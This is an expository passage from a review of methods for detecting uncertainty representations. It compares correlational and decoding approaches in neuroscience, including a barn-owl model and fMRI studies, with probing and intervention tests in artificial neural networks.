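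Hodapp and Meyniel (2026), in *Neuromodulatory systems partially account for the topography of cortical networks of learning*, applied this procedure to four fMRI experiments. Participants learned from sequences of events, for example two tones whose probabilities sometimes changed without warning. They reported their confidence only occasionally, so the researchers calculated an ideal observer's confidence after every event, as the logarithm of the posterior's precision. Activity in parts of the parietal cortex and the anterior insula fell as this confidence rose. However, the participants' reports correlated with the ideal observer's confidence at only 0.16 to 0.29 on average. Noise in the ratings probably explains some of the gap, but the participants' uncertainty may also have differed from the ideal observer's, and the researchers could search only for the ideal observer's.

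Different proxies for uncertainty can also correlate with activity in different parts of the brain. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* reports results for two proxies in a task where people chose between options. Total uncertainty, the combined uncertainty of all the options, correlated with higher activity in regions including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior insula. Relative uncertainty, the difference in uncertainty between the options, correlated with lower activity in a large cluster centred on the occipital cortex.

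A search this wide will find correlates by chance. Chen, Taylor and colleagues point out that imaging studies involve separate inferences at tens of thousands of locations. If there are 50,000 voxels and uncertainty affects none of them, about 2,500 will pass a test at p < 0.05, and about 50 will pass at p < 0.001. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and used the standard analyses of the time to find brain regions that predicted social emotions.

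Both uncertainty studies above used a common correction for false positives. They kept only voxels with p < 0.001, then kept only clusters of these voxels that were too large to be likely by chance. The cutoff for cluster size was set so that the nominal probability of even one false cluster in the whole brain was 5 per cent. The first threshold has to be strict because, when it is loose, standard cluster corrections can let through false clusters far more than 5 per cent of the time.

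Researchers face the same problem in artificial networks. A language model with 60 layers of 8,000 units has 480,000 units to search. If a researcher fits a probe at every layer and reports the best one, that probe came out ahead partly by chance. One remedy is to choose the layer on one set of inputs and measure the probe's accuracy on another.

### A coin in a pond

Vilares, Howard and colleagues (2012), in *Differential representations of prior and likelihood uncertainty in the human brain*, ran the dot-cloud experiment described earlier. Participants could use both the dots and what they had learned about where targets usually appeared. The experimenters varied the spread of the dots and how uncertain that prior knowledge was. *Reduced Context Updating but Intact Visual Priors in Autism* describes a later, more concrete version of the task, in which the target is a coin that one of two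 people has thrown at the middle of a pond, the dots are five splashes, and one thrower has the better aim.

Suppose the splashes scatter around the coin with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The average of five splashes locates the coin with a standard deviation of 10/√5 = 4.5 centimetres, or a variance of 20. If a better thrower's coins land around the middle with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the posterior has a variance of 1/(1/20 + 1/25) = 11.1 and a standard deviation of 3.3. If a worse thrower's coins scatter by 20 centimetres, the same splashes leave a standard deviation of 4.4. The spread of the splashes is therefore a proxy for the uncertainty in the current evidence, but not for the observer's total uncertainty about the coin's location.

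The spread of the dots correlated with activity in early visual areas, but prior uncertainty correlated with activity outside the pathway from vision to movement, in regions including the putamen, amygdala, insula and orbitofrontal cortex. The search didn't require these regions to represent the coin's position too. Walker and colleagues think this explains much of why decoding studies mostly report uncertainty in sensory areas, which are known to represent visual features, while correlational studies often report it in subcortical, prefrontal and parietal regions closer to the decision.

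Researchers can use this advantage by combining the approaches. Geurts and colleagues decoded uncertainty from visual cortex, used it as the proxy in a correlational search, and found correlates in the prefrontal cortex.

Neurons in the visual areas may be responding to the size of the cloud instead of to uncertainty, since a wide cloud covers more of the screen than a tight one. Cloud size can't explain the correlates of prior uncertainty so easily, because a single picture doesn't show how good the thrower is. But coins from a bad thrower land in unexpected places more often, so the regions with those correlates might be responding to surprise.

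### What a linear search misses

Correlation and linear regression only detect activity that tends to rise or fall with uncertainty. Suppose a unit's activation is p, the probability the network assigns to the first of two options being correct, and p takes the values 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often. The entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits. Entropy rises and then falls by the same amount as p increases, so its correlation with p is zero, even though p completely determines the entropy.

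The result also depends on the inputs. If the researcher had used inputs for which p was 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the entropies would have been 1, 0.88 and 0.47 bits, and the correlation with the same unit would have been −0.95.

A researcher can avoid the problem by adding the square of the activation to the regression, or by training a nonlinear probe. But such a probe's success is harder to interpret, because the probe may be calculating an entropy that the network never calculates. A successful linear probe is better evidence that uncertainty is already available in a simple form, which some neuroscientists call an explicit representation. Belief and uncertainty can also both be present. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion* reports magnetic recordings from people estimating relative frequencies. The signals carried the relative frequency and,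 from about 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the uncertainty about it, even though the task didn't require it.

Uncertainty may correlate with the variability of neural activity rather than its average. In *Neural variability in the default mode network compresses with increasing belief precision*, participants estimated the ratio of two kinds of marble from a series of samples, and the variability of their brain activity fell as their beliefs became more precise. A regression on the mean signal could miss this.

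### Four criteria

A reliable correlation doesn't establish what the activity represents. Walker and colleagues set out four criteria for claims about representation: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Neuroscientists often apply these criteria under other names. A result can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Activations are *sensitive* to uncertainty if they change when it changes. In *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, monkeys reached for targets whose positions they had to estimate from more or less informative cues. Neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex passed this test, firing more when uncertainty was higher, but neurons in the primary motor cortex did not. The increase came from premotor neurons that preferred directions at right angles or opposite to the eventual reach. Those that preferred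 the direction of the reach showed no correlation with uncertainty. One interpretation is that the neurons were giving more weight to less likely movements, in which case the activity is part of a distribution over directions and not a separate signal for uncertainty.

*Specificity* means that the activations still follow uncertainty when the researcher holds a related feature constant. For example, a region whose activity varies with a grating's contrast will correlate with uncertainty about the grating's tilt. If the correlation disappears among gratings of equal contrast, the region fails the test. Bang and Fleming found activity that passed such a test. They made judgements about moving dots uncertain in two ways, by weakening the motion and by bringing its direction closer to the boundary between two categories. Activity still followed uncertainty when either factor was constant, so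 neither alone could explain the activity.

Proxies from a model of the observer are prone to the same problem, because the quantities in such a model tend to be correlated. In *Neural mechanisms in resolving prior and likelihood uncertainty in scene recognition*, the certainty of the evidence, the certainty of the prior and surprise each correlated with activity in nearly all of six brain regions, mainly because the three correlated with each other. A single regression on all three then linked higher visual areas to the certainty of the evidence.

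This remedy takes a lot of data. If u and z in the regression above correlate at 0.9, the variance of the estimate of β₁ is 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3 times what it would be without the correlation, so the researcher needs about five times as many trials for the same precision. Designing the task so that u and z vary separately is often better. Expected reward, for example, usually rises with the probability of being right. *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability* describes a task that separated them and a region whose activity followed the posterior probability independently of expected reward. Walker and colleagues recommend varying the prior for the same reason. In the pond example, identical splashes leave more uncertainty after a bad throw than after a good one, so a change in the picture can't account for the difference.

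*Invariance* requires that activations representing uncertainty in general stay the same when a feature unrelated to uncertainty changes but the uncertainty doesn't. Michael and colleagues asked people to sort objects sometimes by colour and sometimes by shape, and found a common signal that followed uncertainty about whichever feature people were sorting by. Hodapp and Meyniel compared whole-brain maps from four experiments, which differed in whether people saw or heard the events and in what they had to learn. Their maps for confidence correlated across all four. Their maps for surprise failed the test, because they were similar across the three experiments on probabilities but did not correlate strongly with the map from the experiment on rewards. The confidence result is still limited evidence of invariance, because a voxel contains many neurons, and different ones could be active in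 different tasks.

*Functionality* requires the activations to affect what the system does. Suppose that activity in some region rises with the spread of the splashes, but that when the spread is wide, people rely on the thrower's record equally whether the region is active or quiet. The region would be sensitive to uncertainty but fail the functionality test. McGuire and colleagues come closer to showing functionality. They used an ideal observer to find activity that followed uncertainty, removed from it everything the ideal observer could predict, and showed that the remainder still correlated with behaviour. Vilares and colleagues have weaker evidence. Activity in the putamen predicted whether participants tended to rely more on the prior or on the dots, but people who differ in one brain signal may differ in many other ways.

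Correlational studies always test sensitivity, because that is what they search for. They also test invariance more often than decoding studies do, and specificity somewhat more often. Invariance is easier for them to test because the same regression works for colours, shapes and tones, whereas a researcher with a decoder for tilt would have to build another for pitch. Decoding studies, at least those that use population codes, are stronger on functionality because they can compare the uncertainty on each trial with behaviour.

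### The same tests in artificial networks

For an artificial network, the proxy might be the entropy of an ideal observer's posterior, or whether the network answers a question correctly. A researcher trains a probe to predict the proxy from the activations. A powerful probe can learn a task that the network itself hasn't learned, so high accuracy on new inputs is not conclusive evidence of sensitivity.

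Hewitt and Liang proposed the standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that label words by part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that such a probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real labels and 95 on the random ones has a selectivity of 2 points. A simpler probe that scores 96 and 70 has a selectivity of 26 points, so it is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar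 accuracy.

Other researchers soon found problems with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but the task always gives it the same random label, so a probe does best by memorising the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, since it fell substantially when the activations came from a random model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which accounts for how hard the probe is to learn. Despite these objections, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

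Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but doesn't rule out confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control that is closer to a test of specificity. The probes predicted whether activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success on a task, and success was more common at some positions in the reasoning than at others. Suppose half the activations come from an early position, where 20 per cent lead to success, and half from a late one, where 80 per cent do. A probe that detects only the position would have an AUROC of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half.

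The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. They then trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes had a higher AUROC than the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. The same test works for uncertainty if researchers shuffle labels among questions of the same length or topic.

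Another baseline is an untrained network, with random weights, given the same inputs and fitted with the same probe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of such networks. This can happen because random weights still pass on much of the input. If contrast predicts uncertainty and an untrained network's activations vary with contrast, a probe will find "uncertainty" in them. Accuracy alone may not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang compared a layer of ELMo, an early language model, with a random baseline and found similar accuracy but much higher selectivity in ELMo.

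A researcher can also leave the network out and predict the proxy directly from the input, for example from the contrast of a picture or the length and vocabulary of a question. If this works as well as the probe, the probe's success is no evidence that the network computes uncertainty. The comparison is only fair if the two predictors are similarly powerful. In a deterministic network, the activations are a function of the input and can't contain information that the input lacks, so a sufficiently powerful predictor could always do as well from the input. But the activations can make that information easier to extract.

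Matching the inputs is equivalent to holding contrast constant. If a network fails more often on long questions, the researcher can pair each question it gets right with one of the same length that it gets wrong, and test the probe within pairs. The pairs can also be matched for difficulty, measured, for example, by how often other networks fail. A probe that still works on these pairs must be detecting something specific to this network. But difficulty is also a real cause of uncertainty, so matching removes some of the signal along with the confound. A probe that does worse on matched questions may therefore still have been tracking uncertainty.

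To test invariance, researchers can train a probe on geography questions and apply it unchanged to chemistry questions. The probe will fail if it has only learned which place names are obscure. But it may succeed by responding to question length, because long questions can be hard in any subject, so the questions must also be matched for length. Failure is ambiguous too, because the network may represent uncertainty about each subject differently.

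### Changing the activations

All the tests so far are correlational, including most tests of functionality in neuroscience. Activity may predict behaviour only because both depend on something else. An intervention rules this out by changing the activations while the input stays the same. It also creates variation in the activations, which a deterministic network lacks when the input is constant.

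Suppose a network can either answer a question or decline, and a researcher has used a probe to find a direction v in its activations that correlates with uncertainty. The researcher can add a multiple of v to an activation vector r, giving r′ = r + αv, and see whether the network declines more often. If v has length 1, the researcher can also remove the direction with r′ = r − (r·v)v, which is called ablation. Activation patching instead replaces some of the activations with those from a different input, such as a harder question.

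An intervention that increases uncertainty should make the network decline to answer more often or rely more on its prior, but shouldn't make its grammar worse. Adding a random vector of the same magnitude is a useful control, because a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will disrupt a network.

If ablation changes nothing, the network may still use uncertainty, because two groups of units might carry the same signal and either might be enough without the other. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Fitting a second probe after the ablation can show whether the information remains.

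Successful interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often produce activations outside the network's natural distribution. This may be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways that make the experiment seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

For example, suppose two units always have equal activations, between 0 and 1, on natural inputs. A researcher uses a probe to find that the first unit's activation tracks uncertainty, then raises it from 0 to 1 and leaves the second at 0. Each value is normal by itself, but the combination never occurs naturally. A later unit activates only when the first activation exceeds the second by more than 0.5, and it makes the network decline to answer. The intervention activates this later unit, so the network declines. The researcher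 concludes that the first unit causes the network to decline when it is uncertain, although the network never uses this route on natural inputs because the later unit is never active on them.

*Addressing divergent representations* also constructed cases in which an intervention causes a change in behaviour that would appear only on inputs that were not tested.

Checking how far the altered activations are from natural ones doesn't reliably catch such cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted artificial pathways in language models and tried to identify the interventions that gave the expected answer through them. On one task, standard distance measures at the intervention site did worse than chance in every model, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, and they never exceeded 0.62 on any task. Looking for abnormal activity in later units worked much better when the pathway showed up in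 individual units, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on abnormal activity of this kind. But in Qwen2.5-7B, a more recent model, the figure on a test of subject–verb agreement was about 30 per cent for distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to exchange between inputs. A researcher who uses this method to show that a network acts on its uncertainty therefore needs to check the later units as well as the answer.

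## The two approaches compared on the same system

Decoding studies and correlational studies usually differ in their tasks, species and recordings, so it is hard to tell from their results which method is better at finding uncertainty. Dehaene and colleagues tested both methods on the same computer model of how barn owls locate sounds. Because they had built the model, they could calculate the correct posterior on every trial and check each method against it.

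Cazettes and colleagues used the correlational approach in a study of real owls. They varied the reliability of sounds and measured tuning curves in the inferior colliculus, an auditory area of the midbrain. The width of the curves followed the reliability of the sound better than their height did, and they suggested that width may encode uncertainty.

### Locating a sound from a delay

A sound from the owl's left reaches its left ear first. The latent state is the difference in arrival time between the ears. In the model, as in earlier behavioural experiments by Saberi and colleagues, both ears receive the same random noise with a delay between them (the signal), and each ear also receives some noise of its own. The binaural correlation measures how informative the sound is:

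binaural correlation = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

When the correlation between the sounds at the two ears is 1, the sounds are identical apart from the delay, and when it is 0, they are unrelated and carry no information about the delay. Dehaene and colleagues used four levels between about 0.1 and 0.94. They also added a fixed amount of noise inside the ear, because the model didn't fit the owls' behaviour without it.

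The ideal observer shifts the sound from one ear against the sound from the other and calculates how well they match at each shift, δ. The measure of this match is the cross-covariance, C(δ). If the observer knows the noise level, the log posterior is

log p(δ | sounds) = k C(δ) + constant

This holds for delays of up to 250 microseconds in either direction. The prior rules out longer delays because the owl's head is too small to produce them. The factor k is larger when there is less noise, so cleaner sounds give narrower posteriors on average. But C(δ) also depends on the exact noise on each trial. By chance, one noisy sound may have a single clear best match, while another has several that are almost as good. The observer's uncertainty therefore varies from trial to trial even when the binaural correlation stays the same.

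In experiments the binaural correlation usually changes unpredictably from trial to trial, so Dehaene and colleagues also derived an ideal observer that is not given its value. This observer averages over the possible noise levels, which amounts to dividing C(δ) by the energy of the sounds and applying a further nonlinear function. Its behaviour resembled that of real owls, whose head turns become more variable and more biased towards the front as the binaural correlation falls. The limited range of delays explains the bias. If the true delay is 150 microseconds, noise can lead to an estimate of 0, which is 150 too low, but not to one that is 150 too high, because 300 is outside the range.

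Dehaene and colleagues then built two populations of model neurons to do these calculations. In their model of the inferior colliculus, each of 44 neurons measures the match at one of 11 delays in one of four frequency bands. Any negative result becomes zero, because neurons can't fire at negative rates. In their model of the optic tectum, a later area that owls use to orient themselves, neurons combine the frequency bands, divide by the energy and apply the nonlinear function. The tuning curves of these neurons resembled those of neurons in real owls.

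### Four readouts of the same activity

For the decoding approach, Dehaene and colleagues assumed that a weighted sum of the activity gives the log posterior, and fitted a separate set of weights for each of 25 candidate delays. On each new trial, they used the weighted sums as 25 log probabilities, converted these to probabilities that add up to one, and calculated the variance of the resulting distribution.

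They compared the logarithm of this variance with the ideal observer's using R², the share of the variation between trials that an estimate accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. The decoded variance had an R² above 0.95 at every level of binaural correlation in both populations.

For the correlational approach, they took features that other studies had linked to average uncertainty and used them to estimate uncertainty on single trials. These features included the total activity and its width, meaning how widely it spread over the neurons' preferred delays. They also tried a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity, with weights chosen to best predict the ideal observer's log variance. They fitted each estimate on half the trials and tested it on the other half.

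The width and height of the tuning curves both varied with the binaural correlation, so a correlational study would have identified either as a correlate of uncertainty. On single trials, though, width, total activity and the weighted sum all gave poor estimates. The weighted sum did best of the three, but it got worse as the sounds became clearer. More complicated features, such as the ratio of total activity to width or the products of different neurons' activities, did not solve the problem.

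### How averages can hide a bad estimate

A feature of the activity can follow average uncertainty perfectly and still carry little information about the uncertainty on a single trial. Suppose that in a low-noise condition the uncertainty is 1 or 3 and the feature is 5 or 15, with all four combinations equally common. In a high-noise condition the uncertainty is 3 or 5 and the feature is 15 or 25, again with all four combinations equally common.

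| Condition | Uncertainty | Average uncertainty | Feature | Average feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 1 or 3 | 2 | 5 or 15 | 10 |
| High noise | 3 or 5 | 4 | 15 or 25 | 20 |

The averages correlate perfectly. Any two points lie on a line, but a third condition that continued the pattern, with averages of 6 and 30, would lie on the same one. A researcher who plotted only averages would conclude that the feature is an excellent measure of uncertainty.

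On single trials from the two conditions in the table, the correlation is 0.5, so R² is 0.25. A feature value of 15, for example, can occur with an uncertainty of 1, 3 or 5. Within either condition R² is zero, because each value of the feature is equally common at both levels of uncertainty. An animal that used this feature could tell roughly how noisy the condition was, but not whether the sound it had just heard was easy.

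The problem remains with single-trial data if the researcher pools the conditions. Suppose the high-noise condition is much noisier, with uncertainties of 11 or 13 and feature values of 55 or 65. R² over all trials rises to 0.92, but only because the conditions are further apart, and it is still zero within each condition. Dehaene and colleagues avoided this by reporting R² separately for each level of binaural correlation, even where they had fitted a single estimate to all levels together.

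### Why a linear code does not make uncertainty linear

It may seem odd that a weighted sum of the activity failed when the successful decoder also used weighted sums. The decoder's weighted sums gave the log posterior at each delay, but the variance of a posterior is generally not a weighted sum of its logarithms. In a linear probabilistic population code,

log p(s | r) = Σ hᵢ(s) rᵢ + constant

where hᵢ(s) is the weight of neuron i for the candidate value s. There is one special case in which a single weighted sum gives the uncertainty. If every weight is a quadratic function of s, hᵢ(s) = aᵢ + bᵢs + cᵢs², then the log posterior is also quadratic. The posterior is a bell curve, with

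precision = −2 Σ cᵢ rᵢ

In the Poisson code with bell-shaped tuning curves described earlier, for example, all neurons have the same cᵢ, so precision is proportional to the total spike count. This may be why some people assume that total activity measures uncertainty in every linear code, a mistake Dehaene and colleagues warn against.

A case with only two possible delays shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that a sound comes either from the left, with a delay of −100 microseconds, or from the right, with a delay of +100. Two neurons form a linear code in which the log odds in favour of the right are r₁ − r₂, the difference between their spike counts. If they fire 2 and 0 spikes, the probability of the right is 0.88, and if they fire 0 and 2, it is 0.12. The standard deviation of the posterior is 65 microseconds in both cases. If each neuron fires one spike, the standard deviation is 100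 microseconds, because the two sides are equally probable.

No weighted sum of r₁ and r₂ can reproduce these numbers, even with a constant added. The pattern (1, 1) is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so any such sum gives it the average of their two values. If the sum gives the correct 65 for both of those patterns, it also gives 65 for (1, 1), where the correct value is 100. The decoder can reproduce the numbers because it first calculates the log odds and then converts them to probabilities, which is a nonlinear step.

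In the owl model, the weights are not simple quadratic functions of the delay when the binaural correlation is high. According to Dehaene and colleagues, this is why the best weighted sum did worse on clearer sounds.

### Did the model favour decoding?

Dehaene and colleagues designed their populations so that a weighted sum of the activity would give the log posterior. The only departure from this design was setting negative activity to zero, which lost at most about 3 per cent of the information. They also trained the decoder on the ideal observer's whole posterior for each sound. Experimenters would not have this posterior, so they recommend training on the true delays instead. The R² of 0.95 therefore mainly confirms that the model works as intended. The failure of width and total activity is more informative, because it shows that features can vary with average uncertainty without measuring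 momentary uncertainty.

Decoding failed when Dehaene and colleagues changed the model to use an exponential or sigmoid function instead of the step that removes negative activity. The decoded posteriors were completely wrong, and width remained a poor estimate of uncertainty. This matters for real owls because Cazettes and colleagues had chosen the exponential function for its good fit to recordings from part of the inferior colliculus, and Dehaene and colleagues accept that the sigmoid might fit slightly better than their own choice.

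They also tried the decoder on an earlier model of the optic tectum by Saberi and colleagues. That model adjusts for sound energy separately in each frequency band and has no nonlinear step between the inferior colliculus and the tectum. It produces similar tuning curves, but the decoded uncertainty had a negative R², meaning that guessing the average uncertainty every time would have been more accurate.

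Dehaene and colleagues argue that the precise nonlinearity in their tectum model isn't critical. They trained a network of simple units to do the same calculation, and its last layer also gave an accurate posterior, while the other readouts again failed. However, they trained this network to produce the posterior, so the result addresses only part of the objection. It shows that different circuits can make a posterior linearly readable, but not that the owl has such a circuit.

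Experiments could help settle this. If neurons in the tectum represent the log posterior, shorter sounds should reduce activity throughout it, because they carry less information about the delay. In the Saberi model, average activity stays the same. Experimenters with recordings from enough neurons could also compare the linear decoder with a deep network. In Dehaene and colleagues' tectum model, the deep network did no better. If it did much better on real recordings, the hypothesis of a linear code would be wrong, but a nonlinear decoder might still recover the posterior.

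Another objection is that Dehaene and colleagues judged every readout against the ideal observer, not a real owl. If owls used the width of the activity to judge how reliable a sound was, width would be the right readout of the owl's uncertainty, however badly it matched the ideal observer's. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and reply that animals perform close to ideally in simple perceptual tasks, and that nobody has yet recorded from a large population of neurons while also measuring an animal's momentary uncertainty about a sound's location. But an animal can locate sounds almost as well as the ideal observer and still judge its own errors poorly, so good performance is only indirect evidence about its uncertainty.

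The features that failed in the owl model work in other models. Bays (2016), in *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, showed that variation in a population's total spiking could account for the relation between people's confidence and their precision in judging orientation. *Uncertainty Quantification in Working Memory via Moment Neural Networks* (2024) found that uncertainty was related to the width of the bump of activity in a network trained to hold a value in memory. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and colleagues (2024), in *How does V1 population activity inform perceptual certainty?*, used recordings from macaques to test whether simple transformations of V1 activity can reveal how reliable a perceptual interpretation is. Their failure in the owl model therefore doesn't rule out a simple readout of uncertainty in other systems.

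### Correlational studies with single-trial estimates

Dehaene and colleagues' criticism is about averaged features, but many studies that are correlational in Walker and colleagues' wider sense estimate uncertainty separately for every trial. *Unreliable Evidence*, for example, reports a search for brain activity that varied with how close the average evidence on each trial came to favouring neither response. In *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, researchers derived a measure of confidence on each trial from electrical recordings at the scalp, then looked for activity that varied with it in brain scans taken at the same time. They included participants' confidence ratings in the same regression to look for variation in confidence that the ratings missed.

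A flexible probe, such as a neural network, would also avoid the limits of a weighted sum. In the owl model, the decoder computes the variance from the activity in a fixed series of steps. With enough units and training data, a neural network could learn to approximate these steps from pairs of activity patterns and ideal-observer variances, without assuming how the neurons encode the delay. This would be a correlational method, but it could recover momentary uncertainty.

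Such a probe needs a good estimate of uncertainty on every trial, which is harder to get from an owl than from a model. The experimenter knows what sound each ear received, but not the noise that the ear added. In the model, this internal noise has a variance of 0.81 when the sound has a variance of 1, and the ideal observer's posterior takes it into account. An estimate calculated from the sound alone would miss this noise. A flexible probe also needs many trials. When Dehaene and colleagues gave their regression the products of different neurons' activities, it overfitted at the highest binaural correlation and its R² fell below zero.

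The probe may also learn to recognise the condition. *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer* (2024) points out that a population may encode both uncertainty about a car's speed and the reason for it, such as darkness or fog. A flexible probe could then identify the foggy trials and give each of them the average uncertainty for fog. It would do well on trials pooled from clear and foggy conditions but fail to distinguish more uncertain foggy trials from less uncertain ones, like the feature in the toy example. Researchers can detect this by testing the probe separately in each condition.

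Dehaene and colleagues doubt that the correlational approach would be the right one even with momentary estimates, because it might still fail to identify how the brain decodes uncertainty. A successful flexible probe does show only that the information is present in some form, but the same is true of a flexible decoder trained on the latent state. To find out which form the brain uses, researchers have to relate each candidate readout to behaviour.

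### Different parts of the brain

Dehaene and colleagues treat the two approaches as rival ways of finding the same thing. Walker and colleagues argue that the approaches tend to find different things, and that this explains why decoding results come from sensory areas and correlational results from areas closer to the decision. *Unreliable Evidence*, a correlational study, fits this pattern, with correlates of uncertainty in the anterior insula, the inferior parietal lobule, and the dorsomedial and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

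There are exceptions in both directions. The correlational study of dot clouds by Vilares and colleagues found its correlate of sensory uncertainty in early visual areas. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* decoded a latent state, in this case a number, from the parietal cortex. The decoded number correlated with the real one at only 0.18 in one set of scans and 0.17 in another, whereas Geurts and colleagues decoded tilt from the early visual cortex with a correlation of 0.60. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but decoding is clearly possible outside sensory areas, if less precise.

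Part of the pattern probably reflects where researchers can build decoders. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, point out that van Bergen and colleagues' method depends on detailed knowledge of early visual cortex, including how neurons respond to orientation and how their noise is correlated. In later visual areas, neurons respond to more complex mixtures of features, and nobody has a comparably good model of p(r | s). The shortage of decoding studies in prefrontal cortex is therefore weak evidence that prefrontal activity doesn't represent probability distributions.

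### Using a decoded uncertainty to guide a search

Walker and colleagues recommend combining the approaches by using decoded uncertainty as the proxy in a correlational search. This proxy includes uncertainty from the observer's neural noise, which an estimate based on the stimulus leaves out.

Geurts and colleagues used both methods in their study of gratings and confidence. They decoded posteriors from the early visual cortex and correlated the width of those posteriors with activity elsewhere in the brain. Activity in the dorsal anterior insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex was related to both the decoded uncertainty and participants' reported confidence. The results were similar for each measure after the researchers removed the effect of the other.

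In the same scans, the overall response of the early visual cortex did not vary with the decoded uncertainty while the grating was on the screen, and its correlation with reported confidence was only 0.006. The decoder found the uncertainty in the pattern of activity across voxels, so a researcher who looked only at the overall response would have missed it. Total activity also failed to indicate uncertainty in the owl model, but this result comes from real brains and was tested against people's reports.

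Later in the trial, the overall response did vary with decoded uncertainty and confidence. Geurts and colleagues thought this was more likely to reflect anticipation or working memory than uncertainty in the sensory representation. A correlational search that included this later period could therefore have identified the visual cortex from the wrong signal.

In a combined study, the decoder's errors also affect the measured correlation. Suppose that the true sensory uncertainty correlates at 0.5 with activity in a frontal region and at 0.3 with the decoded uncertainty. If the decoder's errors are unrelated to the frontal activity, the expected correlation between the decoded uncertainty and the frontal activity is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and detecting it takes more than ten times as many trials as detecting a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are related to the frontal activity, for instance because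 head movements disturb the signal in both regions, the measured correlation may be too high instead.

Even with a perfect decoder, the two signals might not match exactly. Peters and Azimi Asrari distinguish the uncertainty in a sensory representation from the brain's own estimate of it. They propose that the brain makes this estimate by combining a noisy reading of its current uncertainty with a learned expectation of how uncertain it usually is. If someone's vision were unusually poor on one trial, the estimate would tend to fall between the actual uncertainty and the usual level. A region that carried the estimate would therefore follow the decoded uncertainty only approximately, even without measurement error.

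## When the assumed generative model is wrong

Decoding inverts a generative model, so any mistake in the model carries over to the decoded uncertainty. In the owl study, the same decoder went from nearly perfect to completely wrong when the researchers changed one step in the model that produced the activity. In studies of real brains, a researcher can be wrong about the noise in the activations, the variable they represent, or the prior.

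### Noise

In the earlier example, neurons that preferred −20, 0 and 20 degrees fired 4, 8 and 8 spikes. Under Poisson noise, these counts gave an estimate of 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 4.5 degrees.

Now suppose that the neurons fire in bursts of four spikes, and that the number of bursts follows a Poisson distribution. The neurons produced 1, 2 and 2 bursts, so there are 5 independent events instead of 20. The estimate is (1 × −20 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 20) / 5 = 4 degrees, the same as before. But the variance is now 400 / 5 = 80 instead of 400 / 20 = 20, so the standard deviation is 8.9 degrees instead of 4.5. A researcher who treats the spikes as independent will get the right estimate on every trial, but a standard deviation half as large as it should be.

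The usual test, correlating u(r) with behaviour, won't reveal this mistake, because multiplying a variable by a positive constant leaves its correlations unchanged. If the correct standard deviation correlates at 0.4 with the size of people's errors, the halved one does too.

A calibration check reveals that the noise model is wrong. The researcher knows the true tilts and can compare the decoder's actual errors with the widths of its posteriors. If the noise model is right, the true tilt lies within one decoded standard deviation of the estimate on about 68 per cent of trials. With the bursts, the figure falls to 38 per cent. The check is best done separately for trials with narrow and wide posteriors, because a decoder that gives the same average width on every trial can look well calibrated overall.

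The mistake is worse if it varies between conditions. Suppose the neurons fire 20 spikes in bursts of four at high contrast, but 10 single spikes at low contrast. The correct standard deviations are 8.9 and 6.3 degrees. A decoder that assumes independent spikes gives 4.5 and 6.3, so it wrongly treats high contrast as the less uncertain condition, and a correlation with behaviour could have the wrong sign.

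Researchers can look for bursts by showing the same grating many times and dividing the variance of each neuron's spike count by its mean. This ratio, the Fano factor, is 1 for Poisson noise and 4 for Poisson bursts of four spikes. According to *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, it is about 1 for most neurons in sensory areas of the cortex. A constant Fano factor other than 1 is compatible with a linear probabilistic population code. In the burst example, the log posterior is still a weighted sum of spike counts, but each weight is a quarter of what the Poisson model implies. The Fano factor of single neurons doesn't reveal noise that neurons share.

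Fitting the noise model to data avoids the Poisson assumption, but the model can have too many parameters to estimate well. An unrestricted Gaussian noise model for 100 voxels, for example, has 100 variances and 4,950 covariances to estimate from a few hundred trials. By chance, some combinations of voxels will have almost no noise in the training data, and a decoder that relies on them will be overconfident on new trials.

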